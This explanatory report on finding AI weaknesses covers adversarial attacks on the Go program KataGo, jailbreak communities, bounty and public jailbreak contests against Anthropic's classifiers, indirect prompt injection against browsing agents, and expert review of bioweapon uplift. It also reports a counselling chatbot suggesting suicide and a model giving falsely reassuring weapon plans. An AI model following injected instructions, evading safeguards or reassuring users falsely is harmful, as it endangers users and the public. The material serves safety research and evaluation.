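Tseng and colleagues then tested whether convolution caused the weakness. They trained a Go program around a vision transformer, a network in which distant parts of the board can exchange information directly. With enough search, it played at about the level of top professionals and won two of three games against strong human players, but it still misjudged loops. The original adversary, which had never trained against it, won 2.5% of games when the new program used 512 visits, and a retrained version won 78% at 65,536 visits. The weakness appeared early in the program's training and showed no sign of shrinking as the program got stronger.

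So convolution can't be the whole explanation. Wu's other point, that self-play produces too few loops to learn from, fits both types of network, and Tseng and colleagues also consider self-play a likely cause.

### A circle of wins

Wang and colleagues needed to show that their adversary beat KataGo by exploiting a weakness, not by being better at Go. They therefore looked for an ordinary opponent that would lose to KataGo but beat the adversary. *Human games*, a page of game records from the project, lists two wins by Tony Wang against the adversary, by 36.5 and 65.5 points, although KataGo would beat a novice like him every time.

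Elo ratings can't describe such a circle. The player with the higher rating always has the higher expected score, so the novice would need a higher rating than the adversary, the adversary a higher one than KataGo, and KataGo a higher one than the novice. According to figures from Tseng and colleagues, KataGo with 4,096 visits is rated about 5,120, on a scale where the highest human rating up to May 2024 was 3,877. The adversary ranked among the novices on a public server, but its 97% win rate against KataGo implies a lead of about 620 points, which would give it a rating of roughly 5,750.

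Actual self-play falls short of the idealised forms that, in theory, arrive at a strategy nobody can exploit. A copy of KataGo was unlikely to spend 100 moves surrounding a group that its own network rated as safe. KataGo was part of a circle despite being far stronger than any human, although some researchers had argued that circles should become rarer in games like Go as players get stronger.

### Pelrine's wins without a computer

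Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the research team, studied records of the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack himself. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* rates him at about amateur 6 dan, well below a professional and roughly comparable to an international master in chess, the title David Levy held.

To carry out the attack, the player builds a small group inside the program's territory, lets the program surround it, and loosely encloses the surrounding stones so that they cannot connect to the rest of the board. The player then fills those stones' liberties one by one, while the program mostly plays elsewhere. The player also has to hold enough of the remaining board for the capture to decide the game.

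Pelrine beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits without computer help during the games. According to *Human games*, he also won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program that was then the strongest available on the KGS server. In the remaining game he captured the loop, but the program had enough points left to win. He then beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A top human with that advantage would win virtually every game against anyone. Against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, he won six of nine games.

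Finding the weakness and using it took different abilities. The adversary is bad at Go, but it could consult KataGo's network throughout its search. Without that help, Pelrine had to judge for himself whether his surrounding stones would hold and how much territory he needed. The explanation of the attack includes a warning that readers probably can't do it themselves. How much skill a person needs is uncertain, though, because Wang and colleagues give detailed results for only one player. Other people have since beaten several top programs in the same way.

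Pelrine's knowledge of Go was also needed to understand the discovery. The training run produced a program and many games, but no description of the weakness. He worked out what the adversary was doing by going through games from different stages of its training. In the early games, he could find no consistent strategy that a human could understand.

The idea for the project came partly from a position that Michael Dennis, one of the researchers, had built by hand. In it, Black can always win by following a simple rule. Whenever White plays between two of Black's separated groups, Black joins them, and otherwise Black joins any other two. When KataGo played both sides from this position, Black lost 40% of the time. Such a position would not come up in a real game, but it showed that someone who knew how these programs worked could find a flaw without automated search.

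### Why professionals had not found it

By late 2022, professionals had been using KataGo for about three years. Someone who played or analysed one game a day with it would have seen about 1,100 games. By Wu's estimate, at most about one of them would have contained a dangerous large loop. Even that game would have exposed the weakness only if the loop belonged to KataGo and the human attacked it. Wu says a notable case comes up among top professionals only every few years and usually makes the Go news.

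They had little reason to build such positions on purpose. A professional wants to get better at beating people, and a person would see the danger and save the loop. The attack also starts with bad moves. Anyone who tried them would have seen KataGo's estimate of its own chances of winning rise above 90%, which normally means the opponent is playing badly. Players who use a program to find their mistakes would probably have stopped when they saw this.

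People did know about other weaknesses. Wang and colleagues give a list, based largely on discussions with Wu:

- In a ladder, one player chases a group diagonally across the board, and the result can depend on a stone on the far side. Programs often misjudged these, so KataGo has a separate hand-written routine for them.
- Programs sometimes failed to see that a very large group was about to run out of liberties. KataGo's network now receives liberty counts as an input.
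- Some openings are so complicated that programs missed essential moves, and Wu added many of the variations to KataGo's training by hand.
- Copying the opponent's moves across the board diagonal occasionally wins a game.

Ladders are among the first tactics beginners learn, and people play the complicated openings in serious games. Ordinary use seems to have been quite good at exposing weaknesses that come up in normal play.

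The list also includes loops. The researchers write that they didn't know about this weakness until after they had trained the adversary, and that nobody knew it could be exploited consistently. Wu or some players may already have seen a program misjudge a loop, but they hadn't turned it into a way of winning.

After the attack became public, online players found other arrangements of loops that KataGo misjudged, and Wu added some of them to its training. People could find variants quite easily once they knew what to look for. Hardly any professionals can have been looking for such weaknesses, so their failure to find them is weak evidence that expertise gets in the way. It is better evidence that years of heavy expert use are a poor substitute for a deliberate attack.

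### Defences and the attacks that beat them

Wu began to train KataGo against the attack in December 2022. He spent several hours choosing and editing positions with loops, and KataGo then started about 0.08% of its self-play games from them. By May 2023 the original adversary lost all 400 games against a new version of KataGo with search. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of its games against that version at 4,096 visits. It still won by capturing loops, though their shapes were slightly different.

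In 2024, Tseng and colleagues attacked newer versions of KataGo and tried two defences of their own: a vision transformer and a longer form of training in which attacker and defender took turns. In each of nine rounds, KataGo trained partly against the latest adversary until it could beat that adversary, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo.

| Defence | Attack | Target's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training cost, as a share of the target's |
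|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | Original loop attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Hand-picked positions (December 2023) | Retrained loop attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Hand-picked positions (December 2023) | Gift attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| More hand-picked positions (May 2024) | Attack with larger loops | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of training | Adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
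| Nine rounds of training | New adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained loop attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The compute figures include the training of any earlier adversary the attacker started from. The last figure is so high because the vision transformer itself had very little training.

The gift attack is the only one in the table that doesn't use a loop. KataGo plays a move that lets the adversary capture two stones for nothing. KataGo then needs to take one stone back, but the rules forbid this because it would repeat an earlier position of the whole board. As a result, one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. A human would not offer the two stones. The blunder is odd because KataGo's network receives the moves this rule forbids as an input. To encourage a new kind of attack, the researchers had started this adversary from an early version of the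 original one that had not yet learned to use loops.

Wu added positions from the gift attack and the latest loop attack to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, the gift attack, which had won 91% of its games, won none of 200, and the loop attack's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%. The researchers then needed only 293 more GPU-days to turn an older adversary into the one with larger loops.

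Each defence worked well against attacks that KataGo had already faced but poorly against new ones. A person who can counter one loop attack can almost certainly counter the rest, because they all look much the same to a human, but KataGo had to learn them more or less separately. This gives the attacker a large advantage, since the attacker needs to find only one variant that works, even though training the adversaries over the nine rounds took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them.

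The defences did make attacks harder. The new adversary's win rate against the version from the nine rounds dropped from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096. The extra training lowered KataGo's rating in normal play by only about 107 Elo points, so it remained far stronger than any human. Wang and colleagues think that much more training of this kind might make exploiting KataGo require too much compute to be practical.

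### Later work on other games

More recent research has found similar gaps outside Go. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), a program trained by self-play earned a reward of 240 when paired with a copy of itself, but only 4.6 with an adversary. It relied on both players moving clockwise around each other. Because a partner can always ruin a shared task by sabotage, the researchers designed their method to find more informative failures like this one.

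Playing strength can also be a poor guide to robustness. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) compares programs for the card game Legends of Code and Magic. Programs that were closely matched against each other scored 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them. The researchers trained that opponent only once for each defence, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

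Automated search may also come to need much less computation than it did for KataGo. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches directly for game situations in which a program fails, without training an opponent. Its quality-diversity search collects many different failures instead of refining a single one. That could help with defence, since Tseng and colleagues found that KataGo could learn to resist almost any particular attack and that the slow part was producing enough different attacks to train on.

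## The case for open contests: jailbreakers and other outsiders

Another way to get varied attacks is to let in a wider range of people. In an open contest, a company pays a bounty to anyone who reports a flaw. Most entrants will fail, but they cost the company little if it pays only for success. A contest makes most sense if the people who can break models are widely scattered and hard to identify in advance. Those people also need to enter and report what they find.

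### Who the jailbreakers are

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people began posting screenshots of jailbreaks on Twitter and Reddit. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 of these people in December 2022 and January 2023. They started with those who posted most and asked each for further names.

The interviewees included professors, software engineers, an artist, a game designer, a penetration tester (someone who breaks into computer systems to test their security), and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Half had a postgraduate degree, and eight had a doctorate. At least three had no degree.

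Many of these early jailbreakers worked with software or language models, and the researchers could only find people who posted in public, so the group wasn't a random crowd of amateurs. But they had no training in common, and hardly any can have been trained to jailbreak chatbots, since companies had barely begun to set up teams for it.

The participants didn't agree on what to call the activity. Six said prompt engineering and four said red teaming, while others preferred alchemy, scrying or spellcasting. One compared it to hacking at something with a machete. Apart from the professionals, most spent between fifteen minutes and an afternoon on an attack. Most kept no organised record of what they had tried, though many thought they should.

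Most of the jailbreakers worked in their own time, for fun or out of curiosity. Many were also worried about what the models might do. One wanted people to understand that these systems "will break down immediately" against a clever opponent.

Jailbreakers learned a lot from each other. One interviewee thought the active group on Twitter was a dozen people at most, trading ideas in group chats. Professionals borrowed from them too. A member of a company red team described starting with a methodical framework from academic research, which suited systems whose output was a number. When the team faced a system that produced text, it started over and did what Twitter users had been doing for months. This is probably the study's best evidence that outsiders knew something the professionals didn't.

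The skill was also easy to pass on. When someone showed one interviewee a website that generated illustrated stories for children, the interviewee explained how to attack it, and the other person then got the site to produce gruesome pictures. In an experiment with 92 people that Inie and colleagues summarise, participants with no training in computing or language models managed to jailbreak the models. Those who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking more highly tended to succeed more often, so machine-specific skill seems to have helped, though it wasn't necessary.

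The best-known jailbreaker is known as Pliny. OpenAI introduced GPT-4o at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on 13 May 2024, and Pliny posted a jailbreak for it at 2:29 that afternoon, according to VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT*. By the time of Latent Space's podcast interview *Jailbreaking AGI*, Pliny and a colleague were leading a collective of 28 hackers.

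Joey Melo, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike, came to AI by a more conventional route, as a penetration tester. But he told SecurityWeek that as a child he was already editing the files of the game Counter-Strike "instead of just playing the game as it's supposed to be played".

Supporters of open contests argue, roughly, that a taste for misusing things doesn't show up on a CV. But these stories are about people who succeeded. Many children who edited game files must have grown up to be bad at jailbreaking.

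### A crowd paid by the conversation

Data on how ability varies predate ChatGPT. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early exercise at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The researchers hired 324 crowdworkers in the United States to talk to a chatbot and try to get it to say harmful things. Nearly all were hired through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for money. The workers made 38,961 attempts and rated about 35% of them as successful.

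About 50 of the workers made about 80% of the attempts, an average of over 600 each, compared with fewer than 30 for everyone else. These counts mostly measure effort, since a person can make 600 bad attempts. But the researchers also estimated how effective each worker was, using another model's scores for the chatbot's worst reply in each conversation, and found that only some workers were particularly good.

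The workers got their chatbots at random, so the better workers hadn't simply drawn easier targets. They did choose their own topics, and some topics were easier than others, which could explain part of the difference in results. The researchers had collected the data anonymously, so nobody could check what the better workers had in common.

The crowdworkers also missed a whole class of successful attacks, which Anthropic's staff found by trying the models informally. No crowdworker asked for harmful code, although the models had trained partly on Python code. Ganguli and colleagues think that more domain experts might have tried it.

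A few insiders had found something that 324 outsiders missed in nearly 39,000 attempts. This seems to count against the view that outsiders will find the weaknesses, but these outsiders had little reason to look for what the insiders found. Workers on Mechanical Turk earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations, whether or not their attacks worked. Some of them wrote a template and changed a word or two each time, which made sense at that rate but was unlikely to uncover anything new.

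### Anthropic's bounty programme

Anthropic later ran a programme in which pay did depend on success. The target was Constitutional Classifiers, a safeguard in which separate models, called classifiers, screen Claude's inputs and outputs and block information that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The classifiers learn from examples that a language model writes to fit a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules.

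Anthropic announced the programme on its website and ran it with HackerOne, a company that organises bounties. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that it received 800 applications. Applicants described their experience with jailbreaking and answered some open-ended questions. Claude 3 Opus, one of Anthropic's own models, then scored the answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics. Anthropic invited 405 people, all but six of them through this process. Anyone could apply, but about half of the applicants weren't invited.

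Applicants described themselves as newcomers, part-timers or hobbyists, or full-time bounty hunters. Most of those invited had jailbroken models before, and a fair number hunted bounties full time. The group included university professors, people who had tested language models under contract, and keen beginners.

Only 183 of the participants counted as active, meaning they made at least 15 queries and were blocked by the classifiers at least three times. From usage logs and participants' own reports, the researchers estimate that this group spent 4,720 hours over two months, or about 26 hours each. The 90% confidence interval is 3,242 to 7,417 hours, and the estimate will be too high if people exaggerated their hours.

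The participants knew roughly how the system was built and had ten forbidden questions, which the researchers describe as not hazardous in themselves. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, which here meant one that got detailed answers to all ten. The top bounty was $15,000, and answers to only some of the questions earned less. Anthropic paid $95,000 in all.

To decide what counted as a detailed answer, Anthropic had models without safeguards answer each question. It turned their answers into a list of key details, and a language model scored every submitted answer against the list. An answer passed if it got at least half the average score of the unguarded models. Participants found out which of their answers had passed and, for most of the programme, could try once more. The researchers also applied a stricter standard that required an answer to be about as detailed as an unguarded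 model's.

Participants sent in 113 reports, and 85 were left after the researchers removed duplicates and reports that didn't apply. At the lower standard, nine reports got more than six of the ten answers, but none got all ten. At the stricter standard, no report got more than five, and the best participant got six across all their reports.

One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic traced it to a mistake in how it had deployed the classifiers and didn't count it. That was fair for judging the classifiers, but the participant had found a real weakness in the system as deployed, which any company would want to know about. Sharma and colleagues also conclude that testers should attack the whole deployed system.

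It's also hard to know how impressive the result is. The prototype would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, which made it useless as a product. A system that refuses that much will block many attacks even if it is bad at telling them apart from harmless requests.

### The public challenge of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could attack a version of the system that blocked information about chemical weapons. This time participants had to pass eight questions in order. According to Anthropic's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it and had over 300,000 exchanges with the system.

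Nobody got through all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, as a team, won $20,000 for a universal jailbreak. Valen Tagliabue won $10,000 for being first to pass every level, with a method that didn't count as universal. Anthropic also paid the other two, one of whom had a jailbreak that was borderline universal, which brought the total to $55,000.

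Anthropic had announced the prizes only on the third day. The prizes may have attracted better people, or the same people may have needed more time. Either way, a company that stopped the challenge after five days would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

Four entrants out of 339 is about 1.2%, and the true rate was probably lower. A chart in the post shows that all 339 passed the first question, which suggests that the count leaves out people who didn't pass it.

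The argument for large numbers is strongest here. If Anthropic had hired only 20 of the 339, picked at random, it would have had about a 22% chance of including at least one of the four and a 6% chance of including the team with the universal jailbreak. It could have picked better than chance only if it could tell in advance who was good.

These results do not show that open entry worked better than the earlier selection of applicants. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours, while the public found one in 3,700, but chance could easily produce that difference. If people find a universal jailbreak once every 2,000 hours on average, the chance of finding none in 4,720 hours is e^(−4,720/2,000), or about 9%, which is low but not remarkable. At the same rate, people would find nearly two in 3,700 hours on average. The two exercises also differed in their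 questions and subject.

Anthropic notes that its entrants had an easier task than a real attacker would. They learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas somebody trying to make a weapon would have to test the instructions in practice. The company also left its defences unchanged all week, though it could normally have investigated users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers. But a real attacker could take longer than a week.

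The three exercises took a similar amount of work, which makes it easier to compare how they paid for it.

| | Crowdworkers (2022) | Bounty programme | Public challenge (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 324 | 183 active | 339 |
| Hours of work | Up to about 3,900 | About 4,720 | About 3,700 |
| What earned money | Every five conversations | Each report, by number of questions answered | Passing all eight levels |
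| Average cost per hour | $15 or more | About $20 | About $15 |
| Universal jailbreaks | Not a goal | 0 | 1 |

The figure of 3,900 hours assumes that crowdworkers finished two sets of five conversations an hour, the slowest pace that Ganguli and colleagues give.

Anthropic paid about as much per hour for experienced jailbreakers as for crowdworkers. It could do this because people will work for the chance of a large prize, and only four entrants in the public challenge won anything. In HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, a member of HackerOne's staff says the community's curiosity and creativity complement the work of people who build models. HackerOne makes its money from that community, so it has an interest in praising it, but the hourly cost alone is a decent argument for open contests.

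### Gray Swan's contests and the shrinking pool

Gray Swan, a company in Pittsburgh that tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has run public contests since September 2024. On its website, the Arena, people compete for money by getting models to break their rules. The top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

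Kahn says the lawyer just happened to be good at jailbreaking. An AI company would probably not advertise for a lawyer to do this job, so the case fits the argument for open entry well. But it is only one example from a community of about 15,000 people.

The early contests were fairly easy. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that contestants jailbroke some openly available Chinese models within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever contestants could usually jailbreak them within about a day. Companies have since made their models much more robust.

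The targets have changed too. In October 2026 Gray Swan opened its largest contest yet, in which the targets are agents that browse the web. The $300,000 in prizes, from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, is twice what Anthropic paid out in its two exercises together. In an attack called indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, and hopes the agent will follow them. Setting this up takes much more technical knowledge than arguing with a chatbot.

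As a result, fewer people are now both able and willing to do it, according to Fredrikson. The community hasn't shrunk, but he says it would have without a lot of work to keep people interested. This weakens the case for open contests, which relied partly on the fact that anyone who could write a sentence could attack a chatbot. If attackers increasingly need to be programmers, an open contest may attract much the same people as a job advertisement.

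Fredrikson doesn't go that far. He thinks that an undergraduate from a non-technical subject could become fairly competent without years of experience, and the new Arena has beginners' challenges and training certificates. He also needs people to enter his contests, which gives him a reason to encourage beginners. Still, Gray Swan invites its best performers to work on real tests. This may turn out to be the most useful thing about a contest, because a company that can't recognise talent from a CV can watch thousands of people try and hire the ones who succeed.

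Not every contest can be open. The public Arena only has models with safeguards. Gray Swan also runs private contests for AI companies, sometimes on models without safeguards, and admits only people it has vetted who have signed a confidentiality agreement. Even in the public contest, a person has to direct every AI agent, and Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores an agent that is doing something it shouldn't.

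### Entrants look for what the scoring rewards

HackAPrompt, a worldwide competition, had ten levels with different constraints, and the aim was almost always to make a model print one particular phrase. Inie and colleagues ask whether this influenced people's strategies. It almost certainly did. A fixed phrase makes scoring simple, since the model either prints it or doesn't, but printing it harms nobody. One of their interviewees found that ideas came easily with a definite goal, which is a good reason for contests to set one and to choose it carefully.

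In a related complaint, the software developer Simon Willison said he was disappointed that Anthropic asked for a universal jailbreak in its bounty programme, because one that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Anthropic did pay something for partial jailbreaks in that programme, but in the public challenge, somebody who passed seven of the eight levels had no claim to a prize.

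Anthropic set a high bar because making a weapon takes many steps, and an attacker without scientific training needs reliable help with nearly all of them. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, which was their best participant's success rate, and otherwise gets only partial information. For a process with ten steps, the chance of ten detailed answers is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%.

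That calculation treats the attacker as one person whose chances of success at each step are independent, but the interviews suggest that jailbreakers share what they find. Four reports met the lower standard, at least half the detail, on even the hardest of the ten questions, and more than 30 met it on the easiest. In theory, a group that pooled its methods could therefore have met that standard on every question. Willison seems to have a point here, and scoring the participants as a group as well as individually would have been useful.

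Many entrants had worked out how to score well with the grader. The most successful reports mostly exploited the scoring rather than the safeguards, and their answers were often much less useful than the scores implied. Entrants also started earning money once an answer had half the detail of an unguarded model's, so they had little reason to develop a stronger attack. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a better incentive might have produced one.

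A contest also tests a system only against people who choose to enter. Pliny turned down Anthropic's challenge, according to Latent Space. Criminals with a method worth keeping would presumably do the same, since reporting it would get the weakness fixed. A contest with few or no successful attacks is therefore some evidence that a system is hard to break, but it may reveal little about whether the few people most likely to break it could do so.

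### Failures that turn up in ordinary use

Some failures appear without an attack. Inie and colleagues interviewed someone who was testing a chatbot meant to act as a counsellor. When the tester told it about some fairly ordinary problems, it suggested suicide.

Contests like Anthropic's are a poor way to find failures like the counselling one, because the entrants are trying to get a harmful answer. Inie and colleagues point out that someone who spends twenty turns trying to get an insult out of a model is unlikely to be very shocked by it. The counselling failure is far worse, because a person could reach it by using the chatbot exactly as intended.

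People who use a system every day are well placed to notice such failures. Noticing them this way is usually called everyday algorithm auditing. Like an open contest, it appeals mainly because a large and varied group will do things that no tester thought of. A user may not need technical skill to notice that a machine counsellor has said something appalling.

But the user does have to notice when an attack has worked. Anyone can recognise an insult or a gruesome picture in a children's story, and early jailbreakers could mostly judge their own results by reading them. When Ganguli and colleagues' crowdworkers asked about bombs and drugs, the researchers couldn't tell whether the workers knew enough chemistry to judge if an answer was dangerous. Reviewers who read the same conversations often disagreed even on the broader question of whether an attack had succeeded.

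## The case for domain experts: recognising harm and judging answers

The main argument for using domain experts is that they can tell which answers are dangerous. A chemist could have done this for Ganguli and colleagues with the answers about bombs and drugs. A company that hired only skilled jailbreakers could collect many successful jailbreaks without knowing which of them mattered.

### Jailbreaks that get useless answers

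In 916 attacks, crowdworkers tried to make the chatbot reveal personal information. It sometimes supplied an address, but some of the addresses seemed to the researchers to be invented, which would mean the chatbot had broken its rules without exposing anybody.

*The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points out that checking instructions for a bomb takes expertise, unlike checking an address. The reviewer also needs to know how well the model would have answered without its safeguards. The researchers avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 to refuse questions about mathematics or biology, attacked them with eight kinds of jailbreak, and marked the answers. For a model with safeguards of its own, they reworded school maths problems to sound sinister, for example by asking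 for the sum of one bomb and one bomb. They used a second version, with unicorns instead of bombs, to identify and discard problems that the rewording had spoiled.

They define the jailbreak tax as

(B − J) / B

where B is the share of questions that the unrestricted model gets right, and J is the share that the jailbroken model gets right among those it answers. A model that drops from 90% to 45% has paid a tax of 50%.

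The attacks reduced accuracy on mathematics by as much as 92% relative to the model's normal score, so a model that normally gets 90% of questions right would get about 7%. The attacks that reduced accuracy most used a second model to rewrite the request until the target complied. Another method, which fills the prompt with examples of a model answering forbidden questions, barely reduced accuracy. Many of these attacks were about equally good at getting past the refusal, so a tester who only counted refusals would have missed the difference in accuracy.

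Jailbreaks reduce the performance of stronger models less. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tried 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while the much more capable Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%. The strongest attack they tested barely reduced the models' performance. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model much worse.

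An elaborate jailbreak is therefore no longer a good reason to assume that the answer is rubbish. But the questions were all multiple choice, and picking the right option is much easier than writing a laboratory procedure that works, so somebody still has to read the procedure to judge it.

### Graders that accept wrong answers

In most research on jailbreaks, a language model judges the answers. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, tested such graders on 154 answers from models that, instead of refusing, had written something that looked harmful but contained deliberate errors. Five existing grading methods accepted between 57% and 96% of the answers as successful jailbreaks. Letting a grader search the web lowered its rate only from 57.8% to 57.1%. Nobody checked separately that every answer was wrong, so some of the acceptances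 may have been correct.

The graders were also poor at detecting steps in the wrong order. Wu and colleagues took 137 ordinary how-to guides and rearranged each one so that at least one step came before something it depended on. One existing grader, StrongREJECT, had accepted 136 of the guides in their original order, and it changed its verdict on only two after they were rearranged.

Wu and colleagues' own method splits an answer into steps, looks for evidence on each, works out which steps depend on which, and then scores the whole. It still accepted 42% of the deliberately wrong answers. The researchers also ran it on answers that four public benchmarks had recorded as successful jailbreaks:

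| Benchmark | Recorded successes checked | Rejected as invalid |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakQR | 77 | 0 |
| JailbreakBench | 51 | 26 (51%) |
| GPTFuzz | 68 | 15 (22%) |
| WildGuardMix | 49 | 17 (35%) |

Overall, the new method rejected 58 of 245, or about 24%. Its verdicts in these cases differed from the benchmarks' labels, and no panel of experts settled which were right. The new method can also be too lenient. In a later check, it accepted instructions as vague as "tighten until secure", although anyone who had done the job would have asked how tight.

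For some requests, a jailbreak exposes a failure even if the answer it produces is wrong. If a company promises that its model will refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, a jailbreak that produces incorrect chemistry has still defeated the refusal, and the next model may get the chemistry right. Wu and colleagues accept this and offer their method as an addition to tests of refusal. A jailbreaker can show that the safeguard failed, but someone else may have to judge how much that failure matters today.

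Model graders do much better when they are given the correct answer. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical reasoning, an expert reviewed 50 verdicts by a model that had compared answers with a key. The expert fully agreed with 49. In the other case, the model accepted an answer that named DNA damage in general where the key specified breaks in both strands, a decision the expert called borderline. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a biology test that gives model graders more detailed guidance. Experts write down what a good answer must contain and which scientific errors to look for, and three models then apply the list and vote.

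Experts don't have to mark every answer themselves, and it would be wasteful if they did. But marking without them works only if an expert has already worked out the answer and foreseen the likely mistakes. Someone who gets a model to propose a new way of making a weapon won't have an answer key to compare it with.

### Do experts agree with each other?

An expert's judgement is worth paying for only if another expert would usually come to the same one. Researchers often measure agreement with a statistic called kappa:

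κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa, a measure of agreement between raters, is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers reread 1,000 of the crowdworkers' attacks. Counting the attacker's own rating, kappa for whether an attack had succeeded was 0.49. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, the raters agreed about 75% of the time. On the full five-point scale, kappa was only 0.32.

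In *EngTrace* (2025), by comparison, fifteen engineering experts marked models' solutions step by step, with three experts for each branch of engineering. Agreement between experts, measured by kappa, was 0.78 for individual steps and 0.97 for final answers. When experts re-marked some solutions without seeing their first marks, they agreed with themselves at 0.83, so they had little room to agree better with each other.

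The comparison makes the experts look better than they should, because an engineering problem has a right answer, whereas whether an assistant said something bad is a matter of opinion. Still, a right answer is useful only to people who can recognise it. *ScienceArena* (2026) gives an example from the 2025 physics olympiad, an international competition for school students. GPT-5's theoretical analysis was correct, and it chose the correct curve on a graph but then read off the wrong point. The expert grader gave it 0.3 marks out of 0.5. A reader who couldn't follow the physics might have missed the mistake, because the derivation looked sound.

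### Exams written to defeat models

Some experts have tried to find weaknesses by writing questions that models get wrong. The best-known result is Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in January 2025. Contributors submitted questions in their own fields, and a question went to human review only if leading models failed it. Of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 reached review, and the final exam has 2,500 questions.

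The experts' apparent success rate at finding weaknesses was almost one in five, but the filter only established that the models disagreed with the contributor. When the contributor's answer was wrong, a model that answered correctly counted as having failed, so the filter let through nearly all the questions with wrong answers and removed most of the good ones.

The effect can be large. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong answer in the key and the models "failed" all of them, those 3,500 questions would make up 27% of the 13,000 that got through. Human reviewers should then have caught many of them, but the organisers did not expect reviewers to check a solution fully if this would take more than five minutes. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, estimated that published evidence contradicted the answers to about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry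 and biology questions.

A better way to check an answer key is to have other experts take the exam. *ChemExplain* (2026) had eight chemists answer 600 questions without seeing the source papers. On 94% of the questions, at least five of the eight chose the answer in the key. *ChemExplain* also examined the 414 questions that two or three chemists got wrong. If another option had been equally correct, those chemists would have tended to choose that same option, but in 77.5% of cases they chose different ones. GPT-5.4 made 140 errors on the same questions, and 125 of them were on questions that most of the chemists got right, so these look like real weaknesses in the model.

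Problems that experts write to be hard for models may not stay hard. FrontierMath is a collection of original problems that more than 60 mathematicians wrote for the research institute Epoch AI. When it came out in November 2024, leading models solved less than 2% of the problems. Thirteen months later, OpenAI reported a score of about 40% for GPT-5.2 on the first three levels of difficulty. The mathematicians had found problems that were hard for the models of the day, rather than a flaw that persists as a system gets stronger, like the one in the Go program KataGo.

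Models now score higher than experts on some of these exams. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which includes questions about images, experts averaged 22.1%. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Even so, experts found many mistakes when they worked with the same model on longer projects, where the problem is not already defined and there is more than one thing to get right.

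### Expert panels in biology and chemistry

Anthropic asks two main questions about chemical and biological weapons. The first is whether a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Anthropic already treats its recent models as able to do this. The second is whether a model could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to make a new weapon. No exam settles the second question, so the answer depends heavily on what experts find when they work with the model.

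Specialists in virology, biosecurity, and chemical and biological defence developed attack scenarios with Mythos 5.1, mostly using a version without safeguards. They then rated how much the model had helped on a scale from 0 to 4. A 0 meant it added nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search, and a 4 meant it offered the rare insight of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2, which meant the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields, and nobody gave it a 4.

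The chemists were less consistent. Two thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. Perhaps they tried different things, or one of them was bad at getting useful answers from it. With so few raters, choosing a different chemist can change the result a lot. This is a serious problem if the rating helps decide whether a company releases a model.

The reviewers' descriptions of the model's mistakes are probably more useful than the scores. They found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and yield and dose figures that turned out to be guesses. The model first produced optimistic plans with assurances that practical obstacles would not be a problem, then readily revised them when challenged. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them into their plans.

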